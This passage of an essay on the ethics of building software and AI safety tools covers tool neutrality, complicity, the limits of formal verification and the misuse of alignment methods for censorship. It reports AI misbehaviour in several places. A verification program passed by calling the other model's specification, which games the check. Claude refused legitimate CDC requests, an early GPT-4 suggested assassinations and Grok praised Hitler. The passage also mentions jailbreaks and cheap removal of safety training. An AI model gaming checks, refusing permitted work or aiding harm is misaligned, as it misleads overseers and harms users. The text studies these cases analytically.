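To challenge the requirement that values be identifiable, Miller imagines a blind woman who prizes excellence in archery but can't recognise a good archer. Heyndels replies that she might recognise one by the way the archer talks or by feeling how steadily the archer draws the bow. In any case, a fact can be identifiable even if not everyone can identify it. For example, it takes a programmer to tell from the code whether a social network boosts its owner's posts.

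Miller also argues that people can read some values directly from an object, such as safety from a danger sign. A defender of neutrality will say that the metal itself is neutral and that its meaning comes from the people who read it. Miller answers that a message needs suitable material, since an unreadable sign protects nobody. Heyndels points out that Pitt can accept this without changing his position.

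Heyndels's own objection is that Pitt treats artefacts as mere lumps of matter. Describing something as a car requires saying what it is for, because a list of its weights and dimensions can't show what counts as a malfunction. Historians can find out what an artefact is for by researching its designer's intentions, and social scientists can find out what it does by looking for effects that nobody intended. One of Heyndels's examples is an HP camera that worked against fairness, whatever its makers intended, because it tracked a white woman's face but not a black man's.

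The point about functions is convincing, and it also weakens the stadium argument. People may make a chair for many reasons, but as Costa and Andrade argue, the chair is still for sitting on. Heyndels's step from functions to values is less convincing. Research can establish that spikes on a bench keep homeless people from sleeping there, but whether that is wrong is a moral judgement, and Pitt would say that the judgement comes from us rather than from the bench.

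Costa and Andrade think we can judge an artefact by its purpose, how it achieves that purpose and its consequences, without first finding values in it. They apply this to facial recognition that works worse for black people. Pitt blames biased programmers, but Costa and Andrade reply that unbiased programmers could have produced the same fault, and something would still be wrong with the software. This approach is enough for a supply chain, because we can say that the filter exists to protect patients and fails those who write in Portuguese without deciding whether unfairness is a property of code.

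The strict neutrality thesis is probably false, because some artefacts have purposes so specific that they can't sensibly be described in morally neutral terms. Pitt's more modest claim still looks reasonable for general-purpose tools such as theorem provers and text editors, which serve so many ends that calling them good or bad tells us very little.

### Whether a maker can avoid taking sides

Pitt himself gives a good reason to doubt that engineers can stay out of moral questions. He draws on the philosopher Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that scientists can't decide how much evidence is enough without considering how bad each kind of mistake would be. Miller illustrates this with a cheaper way to cast a concrete ceiling. Before switching to it, engineers have to decide how sure they should be that it is safe. That depends on how much they care about safety and how much about cost,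 and more data won't settle it. Pitt accepts that engineering decisions involve values in this way, but he denies that the ceiling itself ends up containing those values.

His thesis therefore doesn't support a tool builder who claims to have made no moral choices. Anyone who writes a filter has to decide how much harmless advice it may block in order to catch dangerous advice. *On Good and Evil, the Mistaken Idea That Technology Is Ever Neutral* argues that designing any technology is a moral act, and that people who defend neutrality usually don't want others to examine their choices. That is unfair to the many engineers who sincerely believe technology is neutral, but they have still made moral choices. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) finds a similar mistake in research on artificial general intelligence, where proposals for "universal intelligence" present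 a goal that involves social and ethical judgements as purely technical.

A company can aim for neutrality in a narrower sense, by being impartial. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) calls technology neutral if it does not serve its manufacturer at the user's expense and, in particular, if it gives unbiased information. Many AI companies tell the public that their models are neutral or that they are working to make them so, and xAI describes its chatbot Grok as "politically neutral". Yet the paper reports that some AI systems play down controversies about their own creators. This impartiality takes deliberate work, and a company that achieves it shows a strong commitment to particular values, because it has put the user's interests ahead of its own.

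### Blame for supplying a tool

Whether a tool is morally neutral does not settle whether the people who make or sell it are to blame for harm done with it. Even if a hammer is perfectly neutral, a shopkeeper who sells one to a man who has just threatened to kill his neighbour is partly to blame for the attack. Conversely, Heyndels's account allows that a well-meant invention comes to embody a bad value if most people who buy it use it for harm, even though the inventor may have had no way of foreseeing this.

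Each side accuses the other of making excuses. Pitt worries that people who find values in machines will blame the machines for their own acts. Miller points to arms dealers who say they supply neutral tools, and to Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who claimed at the Nuremberg trials that he had dealt only with technical matters. Speer later admitted to exploiting technicians' "blind devotion" to their work. None of this proves or disproves the neutrality thesis, since people can also misuse true beliefs. Heyndels, who rejects the thesis, agrees with Pitt that humans are the proper targets of blame.

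Philosophers discuss blame for helping someone else do wrong as complicity. Much as with blame in general, the helper must have contributed something and must have known, or been in a position to know, what it would contribute to. The volunteer's blame therefore depends heavily on how much they knew. If the hospital had written to say that it was doing without nurses because the filter seemed so good, and had asked whether the filter worked in Portuguese, a volunteer who ignored the message would share the blame for the patient's injury, even if the code itself was neutral.

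In the original story, the volunteer knows only that strangers download the filter and that some of them may rely on it too much. The volunteer has no particular wrongdoer to refuse, and withdrawing the filter would also take it away from careful users. Miller argues that expected misuse is a weaker reason against building something than an evil purpose is, because the maker has to weigh the misuse against the good uses. That seems right, but even a weak reason can justify a precaution as easy as adding a warning about Portuguese. Heyndels expects more, because he thinks people who create new technology for many users have a heavy responsibility to consider what harm it might do.

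The volunteer might still make the excuse that somebody else would have built the filter anyway. Thompson's answer, that this would excuse every possible replacement too, addresses who caused the harm. Bernard Williams raised a different difficulty in 1973 with the story of George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job researching them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. If only results matter, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning ignored George's integrity, because it treats his own actions as no more his concern than the other chemist's.

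The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in a collective wrong are accountable for it even if their own part made no difference. This is a strong argument for holding an engineer accountable if they joined a project knowing its aim. It is harder to apply to the volunteer, who didn't know the hospital's project existed.

The excuse also rests on a factual claim that may be false. Another supplier might have arrived later, charged more or done worse work. If the only alternative to the free filter was an expensive one, the hospital might have kept its nurses, in which case the volunteer did make a difference. A volunteer who says that an equally good filter would have appeared anyway also can't take much credit for the patients the volunteer's filter protected elsewhere.

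If someone else would certainly build the tool, refusing to build it prevents nothing, and an engineer can reasonably consider that before starting. But this doesn't excuse building it carelessly, because the other builder might have included a warning about Portuguese.

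## The choices inside verification and testing tools

A safety tool can work as its builder intended and still miss a flaw that hurts someone, because the builder chose to check for something else. These choices are easiest to see in formal verification, the most mathematical way of checking software, because someone has to write them down.

### How a verifier reaches an answer

Testing runs a program on some inputs and examines the outputs. Formal verification tries to cover every input by proving a statement about the program. Abramson and Pike (2011), in *When Formal Systems Kill*, give the statement's general form: for all inputs, program P yields outputs with property X. Property X is the specification, the precise statement of what the system must do.

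A verifier starts with the program (or a simplified model of it), the specification and some assumptions about the environment. Typical assumptions are that the processor has no faults, that nothing stops the program halfway and that no number is too long for the memory set aside for it. The tool turns all this into logical formulas and searches for a proof. If it finds one, no input can make the program violate the specification as long as the assumptions hold. If it finds a counterexample, it returns an input that causes a violation. It may also give no answer, because even a simple program can have more possible states than a computer can search.

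When a verification or testing tool doesn't reach an answer, someone has to decide whether to release the software. Releasing it puts the risk on users, while holding it back leaves the company with the burden of the delay.

The specification involves larger judgements. Drechsler and Lüth, in *Code is Ethics*, take the example of a bank that uses a program to set the most it will lend a customer. Let credit(n, c) be that limit for a customer with name n and postal code c. To rule out discrimination by neighbourhood, they require that, for every name n and any two postal codes p and q,

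credit(n, p) = credit(n, q).

The bank can publish this rule without revealing how it calculates the limit. Drechsler and Lüth argue that every program encodes its developers' ethical decisions, usually without anyone noticing, and that a formal specification makes them visible. The example supports them, perhaps more than they intended. A program that refuses everyone would pass, and so would one that guesses ethnicity from surnames, because the rule lets the limit depend on the customer's name.

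The specification can't include some concerns because the model has no terms for them. In Drechsler and Lüth's second example, a self-driving car's sensors report obstacles as a set of points, and the specification requires that the car never move onto a point where a sensor has just detected something. This model doesn't distinguish a child from a lamp post, or five people from one. A designer would have to add children to the model before the specification could include a rule about them.

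The car's proof also assumes that obstacles stay still between detection and movement. Drechsler and Lüth admit that this is unrealistic, but if obstacles could move at any speed, no car could be safe. The designer therefore has to choose a top speed for pedestrians, and perhaps a minimum size. The safety literature gives 8 centimetres as the diameter of a worker's leg, which is reasonable in a factory but too large for a toddler. Dechesne and Gadyatskaya (2026) write in *Ethics in Computer Science Research* that such abstractions, like technology in the old remark, are neither good nor bad, nor neutral.

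### A proof that leaves out the patient

Suppose the volunteer in the hospital case adds a small program to the filter. It contains a list of urgent phrases, such as "chest pain" and "pressure in my chest". If a patient's message contains one of them, the program adds a notice to the chatbot's answer telling the patient to call an ambulance. Otherwise it leaves the answer alone. The volunteer writes this specification:

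For every message m and every answer a, if m contains a listed phrase, then the output contains the emergency notice.

The proof has two cases. If the message contains a listed phrase, the program adds the notice, as required. If it doesn't, the specification requires nothing, so any output satisfies it. The verifier accepts the proof, and the volunteer can truthfully write that the program is correct for every possible message in any language.

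The Portuguese patient's message falls under the second case. It contains none of the English phrases, so the program leaves the advice to rest until morning unchanged. The program works as specified and the proof is sound, but the specification requires a warning only for certain phrases, and the patient needed one for any description of an emergency.

Adding Portuguese phrases would help, but patients describe symptoms in more ways than anybody can list. The goal is for everyone with urgent symptoms to get the notice, but that has no exact definition a verifier could check. The volunteer could instead require the notice on every answer. That rule is easy to state and prove, and it would have covered this patient, but people who see the same warning under advice about a blister may stop reading it. Another provable rule would send every message that contains an unknown word to a nurse, which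 protects more patients and costs the hospital more. Choosing among these rules means deciding who bears which risk, and a verifier will check whichever rule it is given.

Calling the program "formally verified" adds a further risk, because a hospital manager might reasonably think doctors had confirmed that the advice was safe. Describing it as "proved to add a notice when a message contains one of 40 English phrases" would be less impressive but much harder to misunderstand.

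### The verified helicopter

The best-known verified program is probably seL4, a kernel, the core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. Its designers wrote about 10,000 lines of code and proved that the code behaves as specified. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the design and coding took two person-years and the proof took eleven more. It also describes how seL4 came to protect a military helicopter.

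HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) was a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, that aimed to build vehicles hackers could not take over remotely. The researchers developed their methods on a small open-source quadcopter, and engineers at Boeing applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two pilots or fly without any. Before the work began, professional hackers connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator and flew it themselves.

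The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software and proved that common memory errors could not occur, that the quadcopter would discard any message without valid credentials, and that any valid command it received would eventually reach the motors. The hackers spent six weeks with the full source code and failed to break in.

The next phase used seL4 to divide an onboard computer into two compartments, one for the verified software that ran critical functions and one for unverified camera software. This time the hackers started inside the camera's compartment with administrator rights. They could destroy the camera software, even while the quadcopter was flying, but they could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that in February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission around the hills near Mesa, Arizona, and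 the safety pilot never touched the controls.

Fisher and colleagues state that they assumed the hardware was correct and excluded attackers with physical access to the vehicle, and they note that jamming could still stop commands from arriving. The proofs also rest on the moral assumption that whoever holds the credentials ought to be in control. They protect the operator's command of the aircraft wherever the operator sends it, and the specification includes nothing about the people underneath.

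A class on ethics in *Proof Automation*, a university course on software that helps people write proofs, takes up this problem. The previous class had covered seL4. The lecturer's slides open by quoting "naive me" as saying that of course we want to make autonomous helicopters safe, then replace "autonomous helicopters" with "military drones". The lecturer asks who benefits, whether hacking is justified, whether taking part is inherently bad, who is responsible and whether the good outweighs the bad. The lecturer rejects the "oft-held axiom" that "verification is inherently good". Verification can serve profound good or profound evil, and automating proofs makes both easier.

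The question about hacking is perhaps the most uncomfortable. A person hunted by a drone might survive by hacking it, and a proof that the drone can't be hacked takes that chance away. But security engineers usually treat the hacker as the danger, and a drone that anyone can hijack isn't safe for civilians either, since the hijacker may be less careful than the army that lost it.

Fisher and colleagues hoped that if military contracts required proofs, companies would learn to produce them and could then make safer insulin pumps and pacemakers. The kernel is also free for anyone to use. Yet the programme's follow-up studies all concerned military systems, including networked weapons, and Collins Aerospace (2024) later presented seL4-based verification tools for "complex defense systems". The civilian benefits may well be real, but a tool builder who uses them to justify military work should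 be able to give examples.

Responsibility depends partly on how the tool reached the drone. Someone who publishes a kernel for everyone is in much the same position as the volunteer with the filter. But the organisation that developed seL4 also built software for the HACMS quadcopter, so it knew what the programme was for. On Kutz's account of complicity, it would share responsibility for the programme's aims, whether or not its own part was essential. Whether that deserves blame or credit depends on what one thinks of the programme, and people disagree about that for reasons unrelated to software.

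### The cost of leaving software unverified

Abramson and Pike worry instead that engineers may do wrong by not verifying. They focus on systems whose failure can kill, such as aircraft controls and computerised medical devices, and argue that testing protects people less well there than it does with physical products. An engineer who expects a certain load on a wing can build it to bear one and a half times as much. Software allows no such margin, because changing a single "1" to a "0" can reverse what a program does. They compare this to an American aircraft carrier becoming a Soviet submarine because one bolt is missing.

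Because a computer follows exact rules, a proof can in principle give a certainty that testing cannot. Abramson and Pike describe this as certainty of safety, relative to the specification and the assumptions. The word "safety" overstates what a proof gives, as the case of the emergency notice shows, but for some failures the argument for using proofs is strong. If a proof could have ruled out a crash in a pacemaker's software and the manufacturer decided against doing one, patients can fairly ask why.

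The usual reason given for not verifying software is that verification is too hard. Abramson and Pike see a dilemma here. If verification is a best practice, an engineer who omits it is negligent or incompetent. But most engineers lack the skill or time to do it, so it can hardly be a best practice. Abramson and Pike do not claim to have proved that anyone has a duty to verify. They want ethicists to work out when such a duty exists, and they complain that verification specialists rarely ask this question. One of the two heard a colleague joke at a conference that it was a pity no airliner had crashed because of faulty software, since a crash would raise demand for verification.

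AI is making cost a weaker excuse for not verifying software. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make verification cheap enough for much more software. A language model may write invalid proofs, but a small checking program rejects every one and the model tries again. Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

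The proofs are narrower than a headline about 123 verified libraries might suggest. The project began with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it fails. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved each program built from these tests would exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantee holds in a model of one type of processor, RISC-V, running Linux with a fixed amount of memory and a single thread. It covers 239 entry points into the libraries and does not exclude other bugs.

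| | Proved | Not proved |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Programs built around 239 test entry points | Every way of using the 123 libraries |
| Input | Anything under 64 megabytes | Larger inputs |
| Environment | One thread, on a modelled RISC-V processor with Linux | Other processors, or several threads at once |
| Behaviour | The program exits without a crash, memory error or failed check | The program's answer is right |

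The last row matters most for people who depend on the software. A library that reads medical scans could swap left and right without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns faults like this, which break the unstated rules for how software should work but rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Crashes and memory errors are still a common way for attackers to get in. The project reportedly took a few weeks, so a company that maintains a widely used library now has a much poorer excuse for not trying something similar.

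The volunteer's position changes less. Claude could perhaps write a useful proof that the filter never crashes, but that proof would not have helped the Portuguese patient, because the filter ran normally in that case.

### Bugs at the edge of a proof

Bugs found in verified software tend to lie just outside what the proof covers. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor, and its author proved that the translation preserves the code's meaning. Fisher and colleagues recount that in 2011 the researcher John Regehr reported 325 bugs that his testing tool had found in various compilers, including CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in an unverified early stage of the translation and in the description of the hardware. After about six years of processor time, Regehr's team had found no errors in the verified middle of CompCert like those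 that turned up in every other compiler it tested.

The compiler's proof worked where it applied, but a customer who bought a "verified compiler" also got the unverified parts. In a talk, Heiser (2019), one of the designers of the seL4 kernel, listed several remaining gaps in its proof. The proof did not yet cover the kernel's start-up, treated parts of the memory hardware in a simplified way, and did not rule out leaks of information through the time an operation takes. A verifier for neural networks can have a similar gap if it treats the network's arithmetic as exact. Computers round numbers, so a network whose output is close to a threshold may end up on the wrong side of it when it runs.

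Sometimes the assumptions behind a proof are wrong. Abramson and Pike report that one of them looked up the formal files behind a published theory of communication protocols because a few details in the paper were unclear. Three of the four basic assumptions turned out to be inconsistent, and anything can be proved from inconsistent assumptions. A few dozen papers had cited the theory, and reviewers had read it several times without noticing the problem. The main ideas were right and the repair was quick, but the repair was possible only because the original researcher had made the files public. When a tool builder keeps specifications and proofs secret, others therefore have to take a good deal on trust.

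Publishing assumptions only helps if people read them. The Ethereum Foundation audited an announcement about the formal verification of SP1, a system for proving that a computer has run a program correctly. The announcement listed its assumptions in the final section. Some were standard, such as the correctness of the proof checker, but others were less so, including the correctness of the mechanism that joins the separately proved parts. The auditors then went through the code to catalogue what it proved and what it assumed. Few customers could do that, so whoever writes the headline strongly influences what they believe.

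### Specifications written by AI

A proof checker can reject an invalid proof, whether a person or an AI wrote it, but it cannot detect that a specification misrepresents what people wanted. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still needed, but some independent evidence supports their argument.

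In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) tested whether AI models extract the same rules from the same text. The texts were the entry criteria of 96 clinical trials, which set limits on things like a patient's age or test results. One model turned the numerical criteria into a formal specification. Another read the original text separately and wrote a program to decide who was eligible. A verifier then checked whether the program always gave the result the specification required.

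When the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, did both jobs, the check succeeded for 59.3 per cent of the trials that Maji could evaluate. In 26.4 per cent, the two versions set incompatible limits for the same measurement, and in the rest, one version included criteria that the other had missed. The strongest pair of models did worse, with 34.4 per cent agreement and 42.7 per cent contradiction. A contradiction could mean that a patient would be admitted to a trial under one version and refused under the other.

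The study probably overstates how often models misread a text. Maji told one model to follow the wording literally and the other to infer what the doctors meant, so some disagreement came from the instructions. The figures also don't show which version was right. The verifier caught nearly all the disagreements, because they made the check fail.

It could catch them only because Maji had kept the two models apart. In an earlier set-up, both models received the same list of facts extracted from the text, and 50 of 52 checks succeeded at the first attempt. But any mistake in the list would have gone into both the specification and the program, and the proof would still have succeeded. Even with the models separated, one program passed by calling the other model's specification instead of implementing the rules. A company that lets one AI system write the specification, the program and the proof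 has no second reading of the rules to compare with the first.

Results on programming problems are more encouraging. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) found in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* that Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8 per cent of the problems in the CLEVER benchmark. The benchmark's own formal test accepted 81.3 per cent. The test and the researchers' judgement differ on more than a sixth of the problems, even though programming problems usually have much clearer answers than medical text. Someone who knows the subject therefore still has to read the specification.

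### Whose work ethics toolkits assume

Most AI products never go through formal verification. Their builders are more likely to use testing software and checklists, which also contain decisions about what to look for and who should look for it. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) examines those decisions in toolkits for AI ethics. In May and June 2021, the researchers collected 57 candidates from research papers and from Google searches like those an engineer might make. They kept 27, excluding toolkits that gave no specific guidance, seemed little used or were meant for classrooms, among other reasons. Technology companies had produced or helped to produce 16 of the 27. The researchers read the toolkits' documents to see how they describe ethics, who is supposed to do the work and what tasks it involves.

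The toolkits mostly treat ethics as technical work for individual engineers and data scientists. Many fit into the software that engineers already use to train models, which is convenient for engineers but excludes nearly everyone else. Several toolkits describe fairness as a social problem as well as a technical one and tell developers to consult the people whom a system might harm. Yet they give little guidance on how to find those people, or on what to do if a manager would rather release the product. Outsiders may supply information or raise concerns, but they generally have no power to change the design.

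A statistical test can hide such a choice in a single number. Audit-AI, a toolkit that checks a model's predictions for discrimination, takes its thresholds from rules that US federal agencies wrote for hiring. Those thresholds are a sensible starting point for an American employer. An engineer who runs the same test on a hospital's chatbot is applying a hiring standard to it, though the result looks just as precise.

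Wong and colleagues chose their sample for variety, so it can't show how common each feature is among toolkits. Their searches were in English and ended before chatbots based on large language models came into wide use. The study also covers the toolkits' instructions rather than how teams use them, and a conscientious team may consult patients without being told to. But the pattern fits what Widder and Nafus heard from engineers, who tended to take responsibility for the component they were working on. That habit is easier to keep when a toolkit gives an engineer a fairness score to improve but no way to reach the people the score concerns.

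Wong and colleagues recommend that toolkits treat ethics as a matter for collective action, instead of leaving it to individual engineers, and help people without technical training take part. Before writing the list of phrases for the program that adds emergency notices, the volunteer could ask Portuguese-speaking patients how they would describe chest pain.

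## Misuse of safety methods and the limits builders can set

A government could replace "chest pain" in the volunteer's list of urgent phrases with the names of banned newspapers, and replace the emergency notice with a refusal to answer. The program would then be a small censorship tool, and its proof of correctness would need hardly any changes.

Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that alignment methods in general are purpose-agnostic, meaning that they make a system behave as people intend but don't determine which people. They presented the argument at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and addressed it to fellow alignment researchers, who tend to assume that alignment is good by definition. They worry that these methods could be used for censorship, which withholds information from users, and for manipulation, which distorts it, often without users noticing.

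Checking messages against a list has no moral purpose in itself, so any moral purpose the volunteer's filter may have comes only from what the volunteer put in it.

### How a censor can use each method

Developers can choose the data a model learns from, train it to prefer certain answers, and control it while it runs. Ball and Hackemann compare what someone would need in order to misuse each of these methods.

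| Method | What a censor needs | Ease of change | Depth of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Control of the whole training process, very high computing power, expert staff | Moderate to difficult | Fundamental |
| Preference training | The trained model itself, moderate to high computing power and expertise | Moderate | Persistent |
| Run-time controls | Access to the running system, little to moderate computing power and expertise | Easy | Superficial |

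Developers routinely filter training data to remove duplicates, personal information and pornography. The simplest filters block certain websites or count forbidden words, while trained classifiers can recognise a topic or a viewpoint. A model can't reproduce information missing from its training data unless later training or a conversation supplies it. According to press reports that Ball and Hackemann cite, Chinese AI companies filter out politically "problematic" material in this way, and the Communist Party's newspaper has built a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. Western models also give somewhat censored answers to prompts in simplified Chinese, because the state has already censored so much of the available Chinese text. This shows how much training data matter, but it isn't evidence of misuse, because the models' developers need not have intended it.

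In preference training, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce more of those. Whoever selects and instructs these people can therefore decide which answers the model learns to give. Some newer methods use written principles instead, and rewriting those is easier than replacing thousands of human judgements. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model answers "safely", plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that it must refuse. About half of the prompts it must refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

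Run-time controls include system prompts and classifiers that check a model's inputs or outputs. They are cheap and take effect immediately, but they leave the model's knowledge unchanged. Journalists at the Financial Times saw the Chinese model Yi-large give an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had flagged the finished text. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from his company's chatbot, Grok, and its tone soon changed, apparently because of a new system prompt. An instruction to be more "politically incorrect" led Grok to praise Hitler and deny the number of people killed in the Holocaust.

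Much of this evidence comes from journalists and outside observers, who had to infer what happened inside the systems. It shows that governments and companies use these methods for political ends, but it is weaker evidence that alignment research made this possible, since censors had keyword lists long before language models. Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that a government can simply ban a chatbot it dislikes. But a ban also deprives the government of a useful technology, whereas alignment lets it keep the chatbot and remove the criticism. Alignment research probably helps censors most where keywords fail, such as in recognising a joke about the president that never mentions him.

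### Deciding what counts as misuse

Every alignment method suppresses or changes some answers, so suppression alone cannot define misuse. Ball and Hackemann count a use as misuse, even on the strictest view, if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information. They also count a use that serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of billions of users who can neither see nor challenge the decision. They acknowledge that many other cases are unclear, because societies disagree about where free speech ends and hate speech begins.

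If Germany, where denying the Holocaust is a crime, required chatbots to refuse to write Holocaust denial, the rule would restrict expression. But the Universal Declaration of Human Rights allows legal limits that protect the rights of others, and Grok's answers show why a government might want such a rule. The definition therefore leaves the question to human rights law, where people already disagree about it. Much would also depend on how broad a range of requests the classifier blocked. A chatbot could refuse to write propaganda for deniers and still explain to a school pupil what they claim and why it is false. Refusing both requests would be hard to defend, although the only technical difference might be a slightly lower threshold.

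The definition also misses some small abuses. A hospital could change the volunteer's filter to block questions about its own infection rates. Most people would call that misuse, but it affects thousands of patients rather than billions of users, and a private hospital's silence may not violate a human right. Ball and Hackemann meant to identify only clear cases, so a builder who wants to write rules for customers will need something more detailed.

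### Systems that obey the wrong people

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call a similar worry the "bad principal problem". The principal is whoever the AI system is aligned with, usually its developer. If a user wants help with a biological weapon and the developer objects, better alignment makes the system more likely to refuse. But if the principal is a totalitarian government that wants to watch its citizens, better alignment makes the surveillance more effective. It also makes the system more predictable and so safer for the government to use, which removes a possible reason to hesitate.

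An early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 shows that a system very well aligned with its user can be dangerous if that user means harm. OpenAI had trained it to be helpful but not yet to avoid harm. When a tester pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow down AI, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI meant to release this version.

Guest and colleagues add that safety work can do harm even if nobody intends any. A company won't release a system that is likely to cause a disaster for itself. If researchers make the system somewhat safer, the company may find the risk to itself worth taking while the system is still too dangerous for everybody else. They call this the "dangerous valley". The hospital that stopped relying on nurses because it had a filter was in a similar position.

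Some safety researchers conclude more generally that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, because its effects depend on who uses it and how. An obedient assistant can help its user build a dangerous system, a truthful one will give true answers to someone planning a crime, and tools for understanding how models work inside can speed up a race to build stronger ones. This is a good argument against the belief that anyone who works on safety must be helping. It doesn't show that all methods are equally risky, or that researchers can't tell which are worse.

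### Whether to hold methods back

Some inventions help defenders more than attackers. Research on better walls mostly protects people, and better ventilation reduces infections without teaching anybody how to make a virus more dangerous. Supporters of interpretability, the study of how models work inside, claim a similar advantage for it because they expect it to do more to make models safer than to make them more capable.

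Ball and Hackemann want researchers to develop standard tests that reveal what a model suppresses, even if its maker won't cooperate. Such tests would seem to help the public, because users could find out what a chatbot was hiding before they relied on it. A company can also use tests of this kind to make its censorship more complete, as it can with the Chinese regulator's thousands of questions. The public would still gain more than censors from tests that anyone could run, since censors evidently have their own already.

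Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, raise a harder problem. Ball and Hackemann report a libertarian argument that jailbreaks are a kind of insurance for freedom, like the private networks people use to get around internet censorship. Fixing a jailbreak helps whoever controls the model, just as making a drone impossible to hack helps whoever controls the drone. The same fix that protects a suicidal teenager from dangerous instructions may also prevent a dissident from reading about Tiananmen Square.

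Ball and Hackemann reject the idea of stopping alignment research or its publication. They point to reported suicides that they link to missing or faulty alignment, and to the risk that an unprotected model could help criminals and terrorists. The danger grows as AI systems act with less supervision. Guest and colleagues suggest the milder measure of sharing some risky findings only with groups that work on reducing risks, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. This might work for a few especially dangerous results, but for ordinary methods the drawbacks look too great. Outsiders couldn't check the methods, and people like the volunteer would probably not get access to them, while a powerful government could hire researchers to rediscover them.

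Ball and Hackemann also ask researchers to write honestly about how others could misuse their work. Many AI conferences already require a statement about ethical impacts, but an analysis of statements from a 2020 conference found that most were superficial and focused on the benefits. ICML's guidelines allow a single stock sentence in many cases. An honest statement wouldn't stop a determined censor, but it would make it harder for a builder to claim later that nobody could have foreseen the misuse.

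### Control after release

A builder who can't predict every use of a product may still be able to limit some uses later, depending on how the product reaches users.

A company that hosts a model on its own computers keeps the most control. It can turn customers away, monitor for misuse, improve its filters and close accounts. It can also offer a powerful model only to selected customers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, under which it provided its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work before any wider release. Most hosted services also include a usage policy in the customer's contract that lists forbidden uses. Guest and colleagues recommend hosted access for the most powerful models, but note that jailbreaks make a developer's control incomplete.

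These controls also burden honest customers. A company that monitors for misuse has to look at what people write, which is a serious privacy concern when those people are patients. Filters also block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the service. Withdrawing a service altogether is a blunt measure, because a hospital that suddenly loses its safety filter may have no replacement.

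A builder who publishes a model for anyone to download gives up nearly all of this control. Guest and colleagues cite research showing that someone with a copy of a language model could largely remove its safety training for a few hundred dollars, using an ordinary computer. The volunteer has similarly little control over the filter, since deleting it from the internet would not delete the hospital's copy or a censor's.

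| | The builder hosts it | A customer runs it on its own systems | Anyone can download it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the builder choose customers? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can the builder see how people use it? | Yes, by monitoring | Only if the customer agrees | No |
| Can the builder fix it later? | Yes | By supplying a new version | By publishing a new version, which users may ignore |
| How can the builder forbid a use? | By contract, filters and closing accounts | By contract, or by training the model to refuse | By licence |
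| Can the builder withdraw it? | Yes | Future versions; existing copies may keep working | No |

Some builders publish their work under a licence that forbids certain uses. The best-known of these are the Responsible AI Licenses. In the version released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, the forbidden uses include giving medical advice. If the developer in the hospital case had published its model under such a licence, the hospital would have broken the terms by launching the chatbot. The developer could then have defended itself much better against blame, especially if it had explained the reason for the rule.

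A licence is weaker as a way of preventing harm. To enforce it, the builder has to discover the violation, identify the violator and pay for a lawsuit, which a volunteer can rarely afford. A government that censors its citizens is unlikely to worry about a software licence. Licences that restrict use also conflict with the principles of open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, does not recognise licences that exclude particular fields of use. The free software movement likewise holds that everyone should be free to run a program for any purpose, which it calls "freedom 0".

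In 2022 David Widder, Dawn Nafus and two colleagues published a study of how this principle affects developers' sense of responsibility. They looked at an open-source project for making deepfakes, synthetic videos that can, for example, put one person's face on another's body. People often use such software to make pornography without the victim's consent. The researchers interviewed members of the project's community about the harms they saw and what they thought they could do about them.

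Freedom 0 was central to how the members described their responsibilities, as were the beliefs that technology is neutral and that deepfakes would have arrived anyway. The researchers place harms on a continuum, from those caused by how software is built to those caused by how people use it. Open source development deals well with flaws in how software is built, because anyone can inspect the code and propose a fix, but it does little about harmful use, because anyone can also get the code.

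Interviews with one community can't show how common these beliefs are, and people who found the software indefensible had probably left or never joined. A safety filter also has a much better ratio of good uses to bad ones than deepfake software does. But the volunteer could make the same excuses, and they leave out the modest powers of the people who run a project, who still decide which features to add, whose questions to answer and what the software does by default. A deepfake program could mark every video as synthetic unless the user edits the code, which determined abusers would do but casual ones might not.

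### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

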